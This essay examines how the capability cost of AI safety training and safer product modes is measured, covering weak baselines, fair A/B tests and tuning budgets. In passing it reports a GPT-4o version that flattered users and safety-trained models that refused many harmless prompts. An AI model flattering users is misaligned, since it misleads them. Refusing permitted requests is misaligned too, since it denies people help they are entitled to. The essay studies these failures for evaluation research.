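The same caution applies when the less safe version is hard to reach. OpenAI retired GPT-4o, which it had found too flattering, from ChatGPT in February 2026, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Because the model was hard to reach, its low use doesn't prove that hardly anyone wanted it, though that conclusion might appeal to someone who favours safer assistants.

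But GPT-4o had not been the default since August 2025, and only paying users could still select it. If 5% of ChatGPT's users were paying, the 0.1% of all users who chose GPT-4o each day would be 2% of those who had access. If only a quarter of paying users ever opened the model menu, they would be 8% of those who opened it. The daily figure also leaves out people who used GPT-4o once a week for a particular kind of conversation.

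None of this shows that demand for GPT-4o was high. Newer models were better at many tasks, and some people who complained about losing GPT-4o may have stopped using it once they got used to its successors. OpenAI would have seen a low figure whether most people preferred the newer models or never changed the selected model.

### Telling dislike from difficulty

Some people do try a safer version and reject it. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, most of the people who tried three versions of GPT-4o chose the sycophantic one. They all knew about the alternatives and could reach them equally easily, so hidden menus can't explain the result. If a company's users switch on a safe mode, use it for a week and then switch it off, that is similar evidence that they dislike it, unless the mode also removed something unrelated that they needed.

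Companies can tell these explanations apart by recording what happens at each step. The table shows the pattern to expect if each explanation accounted for most of the low use.

| Measurement | People can't find the setting | People dislike the setting |
|---|---|---|
| Users who have seen the switch | Few | Many |
| People who switch it on after seeing a clear description | Many | Few, or many who soon leave |
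| People who switch it off after a fair trial | Few | Many |
| Use after the switch moves to the main screen | Rises and stays higher | Barely rises, or rises and falls back |

When a setting is on by default, the company needs to find out whether the people who keep it know they can turn it off. It can ask them, or require new users to choose with neither option preselected. The company also needs to know why people turn the setting off. Someone who turns off a filter because it blocked a school essay might welcome a more accurate one, while someone who objects to any filtering would not.

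Figures from both defaults are more useful than figures from one, especially if the company assigns the defaults at random. The people who switch a setting on when it is off, and those who switch it off when it is on, have both made an active choice. Among such people, the share who prefer the setting is:

share who prefer it = use when off by default / (use when off by default + opt-outs when on by default)

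In the chatbot example, this gives the true figure of 60%, or 4.3 / (4.3 + 2.9). The calculation works because people who wanted the setting and people who didn't were equally likely to complete the four steps. If annoyance made people who didn't want it twice as likely to complete them, opt-outs would rise to 5.8% and the estimate would fall to 43%. Instagram's figures of 1.8% and 97% can't go into this formula, because they describe different features and the younger teenagers needed a parent's permission to opt out.

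## How often are safe alternatives compared unfairly?

Nobody appears to have counted how many safety-tax studies use a weak safe baseline. *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of the field, gives no count in its discussion of the alignment tax, but it does point out that studies of the trade-off measure different things. For example, some measure how models exploit a reward signal, and others measure how scores change when graders control for answer length. An auditor would have to decide which studies are comparable before judging whether each one was fair.

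The remaining evidence is indirect. Researchers have audited baselines in other areas of machine learning, and readers can check individual safety studies for the most common weaknesses.

### Audits in other fields

*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) describes two audits. McGreivy and Hakim (2024) examined 76 papers claiming that machine learning solves partial differential equations faster than standard numerical methods. Sixty of those papers understated how well the numerical methods perform. Chandak and colleagues (2025) tried to replicate seven papers claiming that reinforcement learning improves the reasoning of language models. They saw no improvement, because the papers had understated the models' scores before training.

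The largest audit covers graph learning, which applies machine learning to networks such as molecules or linked web pages. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) used language models to extract 27,723 results from 885 peer-reviewed papers. In 67.1% of the papers, at least one result was significantly worse than a result that another paper had already published for the same method.

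The table adds Lee and colleagues' count of LoRA studies, which is the closest of these audits to safety training.

| Audit | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| McGreivy and Hakim | Papers on differential equations that understated the numerical methods | 60 of 76 (79%) |
| Ritzert | Graph-learning papers with at least one result below a published value for the same method | 67.1% |
| Lee and colleagues | Studies of LoRA methods that gave results at one fixed learning rate | 46 of 64 (72%) |

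The three shares are similar but measure different things. A fixed learning rate makes a weak baseline more likely but doesn't prove there is one. Ritzert's figure includes papers with a single low result as well as papers with many. Wen and colleagues' re-test of optimizers doesn't belong in the table because it measured the size of the problem, not its frequency.

### How bad is 67%?

The graph-learning figure sounds worse than it may be. The papers contain about 31 results each. If every result had an independent 3.5% chance of falling below an earlier one, the share of papers with at least one low result would be:

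1 − (1 − 0.035)³¹ ≈ 67%

Some of those low results would arise by chance. Ritzert tests each difference at the 5% level and doesn't correct for the number of comparisons. If two teams ran a method equally well, the first team's result would be significantly worse about 2.5% of the time. If each paper had 31 independent comparisons of that kind, 54% of papers would contain at least one false positive. The real share could be lower, because many results have no earlier value to compare with. It could also be higher, because a result counts as low if any earlier paper did significantly better, and because Ritzert treats every difference as significant when neither paper reports its spread.

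The size of the gaps is better evidence of a real problem. Ritzert calculated how much of a method's distance from the best known result would disappear if the paper had used the best published figure for that method:

share of the gap closed = |reported score − best published score| / |reported score − best score by any method|

Suppose a paper reports a score of 70 for an older method, another paper had reached 76 with the same method, and the best score by any method is 80. The better score for the older method closes 60% of the gap between 70 and 80. In 38.5% of cases, the better score closed at least half of the gap. A small error can account for that much of the gap when a method is already close to the best, but many of these baselines were probably much stronger than the papers suggested.

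Weak baselines can also hide that a new method is unnecessary. Cornell is a small dataset of linked web pages. In 57.3% of the papers that use it, every graph method scores below the best known result for a plain neural network that ignores the links.

Ritzert notes two limits of the audit. It covers only papers with freely available source files, which leaves out about a fifth of papers at the main conferences. It may also have merged results that weren't comparable because they came from different test procedures.

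### Do these rates apply to safety studies?

Safety research shares some of the causes of weak baselines found elsewhere, including the advantage a team gains from comparing its new method with a weak rival. Lee and colleagues also found that LoRA studies tend to fix one learning rate, which directly affects the many safety studies that use LoRA.

Safety researchers may also find it harder to notice a weak baseline. Ritzert found fewer low results on the Open Graph Benchmark, whose public leaderboard shows the best score for each method. Safety-tax studies use many combinations of models, safety datasets and capability tests, so a researcher often has no earlier score to check against. When two studies overlap, their scores can differ widely, as the two MATH-500 results for s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal did.

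The rates also may not carry over. Papers on differential equations and graphs compare a new method with a rival, whereas researchers who only measure the safety tax, as Huang and colleagues did, have no new method to promote, although a large tax still makes their paper more striking.

The reinforcement-learning papers understated the scores of the models they started from. In a safety study, the starting model is the reference version, so the same error would make the safety tax look too small rather than too large.

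Stoltz and colleagues suggest several ways such errors can happen with language models, including the exact wording of the prompt, limits on length, and software that misreads an answer. All of these can affect safety studies too. Xie and colleagues report a score of 19.2 on MATH-500 for the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, while Mou and colleagues report 71.2 for the same model. Xie and colleagues include the model only for context, so the low score doesn't change their estimates of the tax. But the two scores for this unmodified model differ by 52 points, which is more than almost any safety tax in the literature.

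### Eight safety studies

The next table applies five questions to eight studies from earlier sections. "Baseline" means the simpler safety method that a study measures or tries to improve on. A dash marks an unscored point.

| Study | Searched the baseline's settings? | Mixed in general data? | Compared at equal safety? | Measured over-refusal? | Repeated the training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
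| Huang and colleagues | None reported | No | No | No | Not stated |
| Xue and Mirzasoleiman | Only training length | No | Yes, on charts | No | Not stated |
| Mou and colleagues | Learning rate (range not given) and data mix | Yes | No | By inspection only | Not stated |
| *ThinkSafe* | No, kept published settings | Yes | No | Yes | – |
| Xie and colleagues | No, one setting for all | No | Roughly | In one experiment | – |
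| *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* | No | Yes | No | – | No error bars |
| Fu and colleagues | Partly | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Sun and colleagues | – | Yes | – | Yes | – |

Five of the eight papers did little or nothing to tune the methods they compared. Fu and colleagues are rated "partly" because they strengthened a rival method by switching it from LoRA to full fine-tuning. Mou and colleagues tuned the most. They mention "extensive experiments" on the learning rate and gave LoRA a rate ten times that of full fine-tuning, the ratio that Thinking Machines found best. They also tried three general datasets and five ratios of general to safety data, from 1:1 to 5:1. With full fine-tuning, more general data preserved more capability but weakened safety.

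Mixing in general data makes a comparison fair only if every method gets it. *ThinkSafe* trained its own method on both harmful and harmless prompts, but trained its DirectRefusal baseline on only 1,000 harmful prompts. This follows DirectRefusal's original design, so the comparison is fair to the published method, but it doesn't show how well short refusals would have worked with the same harmless prompts added.

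Keeping a method's published settings is also difficult. *ThinkSafe* kept the original number of passes through the data for each baseline but trained every method with LoRA, whereas Huang and colleagues had used full fine-tuning for DirectRefusal. The two papers also give different sources for DirectRefusal's prompts. DirectRefusal halved the average reasoning score of Huang and colleagues' model, but in *ThinkSafe* it raised Qwen3-8B's from 76.1 to 78.0. The papers used different models and tests too, so these figures can't show how much of the difference came from LoRA.

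### When unequal safety matters

Only Xue and Mirzasoleiman make it easy to compare methods at the same level of safety. They plot the model's reasoning against its safety after every pass through the data, so a reader can pick two about equally safe versions and see which reasons better. In most of the main comparisons by Xie and colleagues, the two versions were also about equally safe, although the researchers hadn't matched them on purpose.

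Two methods can sometimes be compared fairly even when the resulting models aren't equally safe. Mou and colleagues trained a Qwen model with LoRA on safety data alone. It resisted attacks better on all three safety tests, and scored higher on all four capability tests, than a fully fine-tuned model that was also trained on general data. Since the LoRA model was both safer and more capable, there was no trade-off to adjust for. But full fine-tuning on safety data alone produced a model that was safer than the LoRA model and less capable, so we can't tell from those scores which method would produce the more capable model at equal safety.

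A baseline can even fail to make the model safer. When *ThinkSafe* trained Qwen3-4B on the SafeChain dataset, the share of harmful answers rose from 8% to 41% on StrongREJECT and from 38% to 44% on HarmBench, and fell slightly on a third test. The model's reasoning score fell by half a point, but that drop doesn't measure a safety tax, because the model had become more dangerous on most of these tests. After the same training, Qwen3-8B's share of harmful answers on StrongREJECT rose from 4% to 39%.

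### One training run

None of the eight papers is known to have repeated its training runs to see how much the results vary. Several did repeat their tests. Xue and Mirzasoleiman sampled eight answers to each reasoning question, as did *ThinkSafe*, and Mou and colleagues sampled 20 for each coding problem. This averages out chance variation in a model's answers, but it doesn't show whether training again with the same recipe would produce a better or worse model.

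Such differences can be large. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) examines models that lose some of their safety when developers fine-tune them for other tasks, and reports "surprising variance" in the safety results after apparently trivial changes to the fine-tuning. The experiments didn't involve refusal training, but refusal training is also fine-tuning, often on only 1,000 examples.

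Suppose repeated runs of one recipe give scores with a standard deviation of 2 points. The difference between single runs of two such recipes then has a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points, so a new method that beats an old one by 3 points might be no better. Differences of that size are common in these studies. Losses of 20 or 30 points are much less likely to be due to chance.

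### Errors in both directions

The weaknesses in the table don't all make the safety tax look larger.

| Weakness | Likely effect on the measured tax |
|---|---|
| Poor settings for the safe version | Too high |
| No general data in its training | Usually too high |
| Safe version less safe than intended | Often too low |
| No test of over-refusal | Misses lost helpfulness |
| A single training run | Too high or too low |

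A count of flawed studies would not be enough to work out how far off the average published estimate is, or even whether it is too high or too low. For example, Huang and colleagues' estimate for DirectRefusal is probably too high for reasoning, but it leaves out any harmless requests that the model refused.

The second row includes "usually" because general data can also do damage, as it did in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*. That study also tested averaging the weights of the original model and the safety-trained one, which takes little compute and which few of the other studies tried. Testing several simple remedies makes it less likely that one badly chosen remedy will decide the result.

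### What eight studies can't show

These eight studies were not chosen at random. Seven propose or recommend a way to reduce the safety tax, so the sample leaves out most studies that mention the tax in passing, as well as AI companies' internal tests. Even a random sample of eight would be too small for a useful estimate. If four of eight randomly chosen studies had a weakness, the true share of studies with that weakness could plausibly be from 16% to 84%.

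The studies also aren't independent. Xue and Mirzasoleiman reused Huang and colleagues' learning rate and number of passes for full fine-tuning, as did Xie and colleagues, who share a co-author with Huang and colleagues. All three studies and *ThinkSafe* used the DirectRefusal data. If those settings were poor for full fine-tuning, one decision weakened the baseline in three papers, and counting it three times would exaggerate how often researchers make that mistake.

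Reusing settings lets researchers change one thing at a time, but it doesn't show how small the safety tax could be.

Weak baselines are common in the other fields that researchers have audited, and untuned ones are easy to find in safety papers, but any percentage for safety-tax research would be a guess. Readers of a new safety-tax estimate should expect that nobody searched hard for a better safe version, unless the paper describes the search.

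### Why product tests have no rate

For product tests, outsiders can't make even a rough guess. Companies run A/B tests constantly but publish few of them, so people outside the companies don't know how many tests compared a safer version with a less safe one, or how many of those comparisons were fair.

The tests that become public are unusual. The story of the flattering GPT-4o update came out because the launch went wrong, and the figure for Instagram's break reminders emerged in a lawsuit. OpenAI chose which results from its GPT-5 tests to publish. In each case, the result or its consequences helped determine whether the public heard about the test.

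An invented example shows how much this can distort a count. Suppose companies run 1,000 tests of safer versions, and 200 of them are unfair. Unfair tests cause more trouble, so 10% of them become public, compared with 1% of the fair ones. Outsiders then see 20 unfair tests and 8 fair ones:

unfair share of public tests = 20 / (20 + 8) ≈ 71%

The true share is 20%. The bias could also run the other way if companies mostly publish careful tests that make them look responsible.

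Even a test that becomes public may lack the details an auditor needs. An auditor reviewing OpenAI's test of the flattering model would have to answer "not stated" to most of the audit questions.

Court cases can force companies to hand over more records, which may eventually include many more product tests. But lawyers choose exhibits that help their side, so the tests shown in court would still not be a random sample.

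## What would a fair comparison look like?

A fair comparison gives the safe version and the reference version an equal chance to do well, so that weaknesses on either side don't distort the measured tax. For model training, researchers could follow six steps:

1. Choose the safety target, and the tests for it, before training anything.
2. Spend the same tuning budget on both versions.
3. Try several cheap ways of making the safe version.
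4. Plot safety against capability for every version, and compare capability at the target.
5. Check for over-refusal and for answers that make no sense.
6. Retrain the best versions several times and report a range for the tax.

None of the eight safety studies in the previous section is known to have done all six.

### Choosing the safety target

Without a target, researchers can get very different safety taxes from the same experiment. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on ordinary tasks, which can weaken a model's refusals. They compared LoRA with SafeLoRA, a variant that adjusts LoRA's changes to the weights to preserve earlier safety training, and measured harmful answers on 1,840 unsafe prompts. The table shows their results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained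 on GSM8K, the school mathematics test.

| Version | Correct answers | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 45.9% | 5.1% |
| LoRA, most accurate version | 68.5% | 6.9% |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate version | 67.8% | 3.2% |
| SafeLoRA, safest version | 49.7% | 2.5% |

If the target is at most 4% harmful answers, SafeLoRA is 0.7 points less accurate than LoRA. If the researchers take the safest version instead, it is 18.7 points less accurate, and the extra safety amounts to about 13 fewer harmful answers out of 1,840. Someone who chose the target after seeing these results could argue for either figure.

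Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend choosing fine-tuning settings based on a capability goal, as people who use these models normally do, because arbitrary settings make studies hard to compare. A study of the safety tax can do the reverse by fixing the level of safety and looking for the most capable version of the model that reaches it.

The target should specify the prompts and the grader. After training on GSM8K, the Llama model was safer than the original on one set of harmful prompts and less safe on another. The grader also made mistakes when answers were incoherent. Some models trained on multiple-choice or true-or-false questions began to give one-word answers to everything. One replied "FALSE" to a request for help destroying the evidence of a murder, and Llama Guard, a widely used safety grader, rated the reply unsafe. After a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on multiple-choice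 science questions, the share of its answers rated harmful rose from 27% to 49%, but many of those answers were meaningless.

A grader that only checks whether the model complied could make the opposite mistake and rate a broken model as safe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest reporting the answers' perplexity alongside the safety score, because incoherent text usually has high perplexity.

### Equal budgets and the expected best score

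Researchers can show how the measured tax depends on the tuning budget by applying the expected-best-score estimate from *Show Your Work* to runs with randomly chosen settings. If B runs have scores v₁ to v_B, from lowest to highest, the estimate for n runs is:

expected best score = Σ vᵢ × [(i/B)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/B)ⁿ]

The part in square brackets is the chance that vᵢ is the highest of n scores drawn at random from the list. This formula can draw the same run twice, which makes the estimate too low on average, as Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved. Their corrected formula considers only sets of n different runs:

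expected best score = Σ vᵢ × C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(B, n)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and it is zero if b is larger than a.

Suppose five runs of a safe version score 60, 66, 70, 72 and 74, and five runs of the reference version score 73, 74, 75, 75 and 76. There are ten possible pairs of safe runs. The best score is 74 in four of them, 72 in three, 70 in two and 66 in one, so the expected best of two runs is 71.8. (The original formula gives 71.1.)

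| Runs of each version | Reference | Safe | Measured tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.6 | 68.4 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 75.3 | 71.8 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 75.6 | 73.0 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 76.0 | 74.0 | 2.0 |

The tax falls as the budget grows because the safe version is more sensitive to its settings. A team that ran the reference version five times and the safe version once would expect to measure a tax of 7.6 points. Every safe run in this example meets the safety target, but in practice some will miss it, and those runs should still count towards the budget.

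Estimates from a few dozen runs can mislead. In a simulation with 25 runs, Tang and colleagues found that the original formula favoured the wrong method for budgets of 20 to 25. They also tested the bootstrap, a common way to calculate confidence intervals by resampling the data. At a budget of 20 runs, its 95% intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time.

Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, developed reliable confidence bands for the whole curve of scores against budget. They tentatively suggest grading the evidence that two methods differ as strong if the bands don't overlap for a substantial part of the curve, fair if each band excludes the other method's estimate, and weak if only one does.

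Dodge and colleagues point out in *Show Your Work* that a comparison may be unfair even when each method gets the same number of runs, because researchers know better ranges of settings for familiar methods. If one version takes longer to train, computing time is a better measure of the budget than the number of runs. An unequal comparison can still be useful when the version with less tuning wins, because more tuning would only extend its lead.

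Researchers should also publish the ranges they searched and widen them if the best setting is at the edge. Lee and colleagues found that many LoRA studies that tuned their settings reported only the best result, so readers can't tell whether the search covered the best settings. In their own mathematics experiment, learning rates varied over three orders of magnitude, and the ten methods' best scores were within 0.84 percentage points of each other. Of 50 papers that Dodge and colleagues sampled from a 2018 conference on language processing, only 10% gave the number of runs and 8% gave the ranges searched.

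### Cheap safe versions to try

The first candidate is ordinary SFT with a lower learning rate. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools. A lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced its tool-use score by 1.03 points, or about one question per run on the 97-question test, but preserved 9.27 points more of its earlier abilities. A team that tuned only for tool use would have picked the settings that lost more of those abilities.

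After tuning for both goals, Joshi and colleagues found plain SFT competitive with an on-policy method designed to prevent forgetting. They trained models on skills rather than refusals, but their results suggest that a paper promoting on-policy safety training should compare it with well-tuned SFT.

A lower learning rate isn't always better, which is a good reason to try both higher and lower rates. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base on reasoning examples. After one pass through the data, its score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, had fallen from 64.2 to 54.3 at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and to 40.5 at 1 × 10⁻⁵. A second pass at the lower rate raised it only to 41.6.

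LoRA also takes little compute to try, but researchers can't assume it will work. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that it protected reasoning models but did poorly on an ordinary chat model, while Mou and colleagues found that it worked well on several chat models. Training on fewer examples takes even less compute, but the models that Xie and colleagues trained on ten examples refused many harmless prompts.

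Adding harmless examples to the safety training data can reduce refusals of harmless prompts. *STAR-1* (2025) reports that adding up to 915 harmless examples to its 1,000 safety examples raised the share of harmless prompts that two models answered from 68.9% to 78.1%. Their average reasoning score rose from 56.3% to 57.2%.

*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a larger benefit but some loss of safety. Its researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on difficult harmful prompts, then repeated the training with an equal number of harmless prompts added, worded like jailbreaks. Refusals of plain harmless prompts fell from about a third to between 14% and 17%. The success rate of jailbreaks rose from 2.1% to 5.1% with the hardest harmful prompts, and from 3.1% to 7.9% with randomly chosen ones. If the safety target were a jailbreak success rate of 4%, neither mixture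 would meet it, and the next step would be to try a smaller share of harmless prompts.

Harmless examples may work better if the model writes the answers itself. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) found that mixing in text the models had written themselves recovered most of their lost capability while preserving the behaviour the training was meant to teach. Fraser and colleagues found a similar benefit for safety. A small Llama model fine-tuned on its own answers to ordinary questions was much less harmful than one fine-tuned on the answers supplied with the datasets.

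However, later training can make a safe version unsafe. In *Shared SFT Lessons*, further SFT on harmless data sometimes erased the trained behaviour without reducing capability. If customers will fine-tune the model, researchers should retest its safety after fine-tuning, because otherwise they may report a low safety tax for protection that soon disappears.

### Reading the Pareto frontier

Once researchers have several safe versions, they can plot them and read off the tax at the target. Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, published enough results to show how this works. They trained Qwen3-14B on safe responses to jailbreaks, varying the reasoning that came before each refusal. The table gives the average score on three reasoning tests, the share of attacks that succeeded, and the share of harmless XSTest prompts the model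 refused.

| Reasoning in the safety examples | Reasoning score | Successful attacks | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 80.0 | 60.0% | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1's usual reasoning | 79.1 | 58.0% | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, told to consider safety | 80.0 | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, with stricter instructions | 76.6 | 6.7% | 10.7% |
| Short reasoning from GPT-4o | 77.0 | 12.7% | 6.0% |
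| A fixed template | 79.0 | 2.7% | 14.7% |
| None | 66.8 | 1.3% | 4.0% |

If the target is at most 15% successful attacks, the best version has a reasoning tax of zero. At 5%, the best version uses the template and has a tax of one point, but its refusal rate on harmless prompts is 12 percentage points higher. At 2%, only the version without reasoning qualifies, and the tax is 13.2 points.

That jump is weak evidence of a steep tradeoff. The safety test used 50 harmful questions with three kinds of attack, so 1.3% is two successful attacks and 2.7% is four. Nearly all of the 13.2 points come from one coding test, where the score fell from 63.9 to 25.9. A larger safety test, or one more way of making the safe version, could completely change that end of the frontier.

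The over-refusal figures may also be too low. Zhang and colleagues put 100 of XSTest's safe prompts in the training data and tested the model on the other 150, so the model had already been trained on very similar prompts. A test with prompts unlike those in the training data would be a better check.

Over-refusal can be the largest loss even when reasoning declines only slightly. After DirectRefusal training in *ThinkSafe*, Qwen3-0.6B's reasoning score fell by 4.3 points, while its refusal rate on harmless XSTest prompts rose from 5.2% to 83.6%. The model still gave harmful answers to 44% of HarmBench requests.

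### Repeating the training

Fraser and colleagues measured how much luck affects safety scores. They fine-tuned models with the same data and settings but five different random seeds, which control chance events such as the order of the examples. After four passes through one dataset, a small Llama model complied with 73% of unsafe requests when trained with one seed and 82% when trained with another. The models also chose their words partly at random, which added to the difference.

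Researchers can limit repeated training by searching with single runs, then retraining only the best safe and reference versions with new seeds. They should score these final runs on questions they didn't use in the search. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 2 points across runs, and a team trains each version five times. If the average scores differ by 3 points, the 95% confidence interval for the tax is about 0.1 to 5.9 points. With 20 runs of each version, it would be about 1.7 to 4.3.

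The REFORMS checklist by Kapoor and colleagues already asks scientists who use machine learning to describe their tuning, justify their baselines and report uncertainty. Reviewers of safety papers could ask for the same.

### A procedure for products

A fair product test needs some different steps, because the safe version's success depends on how people encounter it:

1. Put as much design work into the safe version as into the reference version.
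2. Make both equally easy to reach, and choose each user's default at random.
3. Compare everyone assigned to each group, including people who change the setting or leave.
4. Estimate separately how the setting affects the people who use it.
5. Fix the length of the test in advance, and ask for ratings again some weeks later.
6. Measure harm as well as satisfaction.

The company could equalise the design work by giving both teams the same amount of time and the same number of trial users, and by starting the main test only when both versions are ready.

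If the company assigns the default at random, both groups have the same switch in the same place, and the only difference is whether it starts on or off. The company can then measure the effect of the default separately from demand.

A fair comparison includes everyone who was given each version, so that unhappy users who leave still count. Suppose 900 users of the safe version would rate it 70 and 100 would rate it 20, for an average of 65. If those 100 leave before the survey, the company records an average of 70. It should try to survey people who left and report how many left each group.

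A fixed end date prevents the company from stopping the test on a day when its preferred version happens to be ahead. Later ratings help reveal novelty effects. To measure harm, the company could ask users about sleep, relationships or money. To look for harms too rare to show up in an A/B test, it could test both versions in scripted conversations with simulated vulnerable users.

### Being offered a setting and using it

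Suppose a company offers a new safe mode to a random half of its users, and a quarter of that half switch it on. The other half can't get the mode. Average satisfaction is 69.5 among users offered the mode and 70 among the rest, so the offer lowered average satisfaction by half a point.

Within the group that got the offer, average satisfaction is 71 among people who switched the mode on and 69 among those who didn't. People chose whether to use the mode, and those who did may have been happier to begin with, so the 2-point difference doesn't establish that the mode raises satisfaction.

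The random offer allows a better estimate:

effect of use = difference in average satisfaction / difference in share using the mode

This gives −0.5 / 0.25 = −2 points. The people who switched the mode on would have averaged 73 without it, so the mode made them less satisfied, although they were still more satisfied than everyone else.

The calculation assumes that the offer affects satisfaction only by getting people to use the mode. If the offer arrives in an annoying pop-up, some of the half-point loss comes from the pop-up but is wrongly included in the mode's estimated effect. The estimate is also four times as uncertain as the effect of the offer, because dividing by 0.25 multiplies the error too.

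The same formula works when the default is assigned at random. Suppose 85% of people use a mode when it is on by default and 5% use it when it is off by default, and average satisfaction is 0.8 points lower in the first group. The estimated effect of using the mode is −0.8 / 0.80 = −1 point. This estimate applies to people who would keep either default, and it may not hold for the 5% who switch the mode on or the 15% who switch it off. The calculation assumes that nobody deliberately does the opposite of the default and that people don't resent finding the mode already on.

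### Is the loss small enough?

A company may accept a small loss of satisfaction in return for more safety. Non-inferiority testing, which medical researchers use to check that a new treatment isn't much worse than an existing one, suits this decision. Before the test, the company sets a margin, the largest loss it would accept. The safe version passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for the loss is below the margin.

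Suppose the margin is 2 points on a 100-point scale, individual ratings have a standard deviation of 20, and the safe version scores 0.6 points lower. With n users in each group, the interval is:

loss ± 1.96 × 20 × √(2/n)

| Users in each group | 95% interval for the loss | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | −2.2 to 3.4 | Not shown to be acceptable |
| 4,000 | −0.3 to 1.5 | Passes |
| 40,000 | 0.3 to 0.9 | Passes, with a small real loss |

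An ordinary significance test would show no significant difference in the first two cases and a significant loss in the third. A supporter of the safeguard could misuse the first result as proof that it does no harm, and an opponent could misuse the third to reject a safeguard even though the loss is well within the margin.

Joshi and colleagues use a related rule for choosing training settings. They fix how much of its earlier ability a model may lose, then pick the version that learns the new task best within that limit. Their rule uses the measured loss without a confidence interval, so a version could pass by luck even if its true loss is above the limit.

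If few people use a bad safeguard, it can pass a non-inferiority test because its effect on them is diluted in the overall result. The company should therefore set a second margin for the effect on the people who use it. A badly made reference version would also make the test too easy to pass.

### Expense, haste and endless tuning

Tuning both versions properly often costs less than critics might expect. Each of Huang and colleagues' DirectRefusal runs took ten minutes on eight GPUs, so 20 runs would take about 27 GPU-hours, plus testing. Joshi and colleagues found two ways to make tuning cheaper without choosing much worse settings. One is to test only a small sample of the model's earlier abilities during the search, and the other is to use the abilities the model has kept to guide which settings to try next.

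For the largest models, even a few extra runs may be too expensive, and an outside team can't match the months a company spent on its product. The team can still state its budget and present its result as an upper limit on the attainable tax.

A company could object that a carefully tuned safe version is unrealistic, because competition would force it to release a rushed one. That is a good reason to measure the rushed version as well, since people choosing an assistant this month can only use what has been released, but regulators still need to know how low the tax could be with careful tuning.

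Extensive tuning can also make a real loss seem to disappear. Suppose a team makes 100 safe versions that all have a true tax of 3 points, and scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2. On average, the highest score will be about 5 points above that version's true level, so the version will seem to beat the reference by 2. Fixing the tuning budget in advance, retraining the winner and testing it on new questions would expose the mistake. The team should also keep some harmful prompts for the final test, or it may select a version that is safe only on the prompts used for tuning. It should report how much tuning it did, since months of tuning are a development tax even if the performance tax is zero.

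Studies could report both the tax as shipped and the lowest known tax, each with its safety level, over-refusal rate, tuning budget and date. Claude Fable 5.1's loss of 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is a tax as shipped. In research on s1.1-7B, the standard DirectRefusal recipe had a reasoning tax of 39 points, while Xie and colleagues' best version had none at almost the same level of safety. When the two figures are that far apart, a developer should change the recipe before giving up on the safeguard. If both stay high after several teams have tried to lower them, regulators have a stronger reason to consider whether to require every developer to accept the loss.
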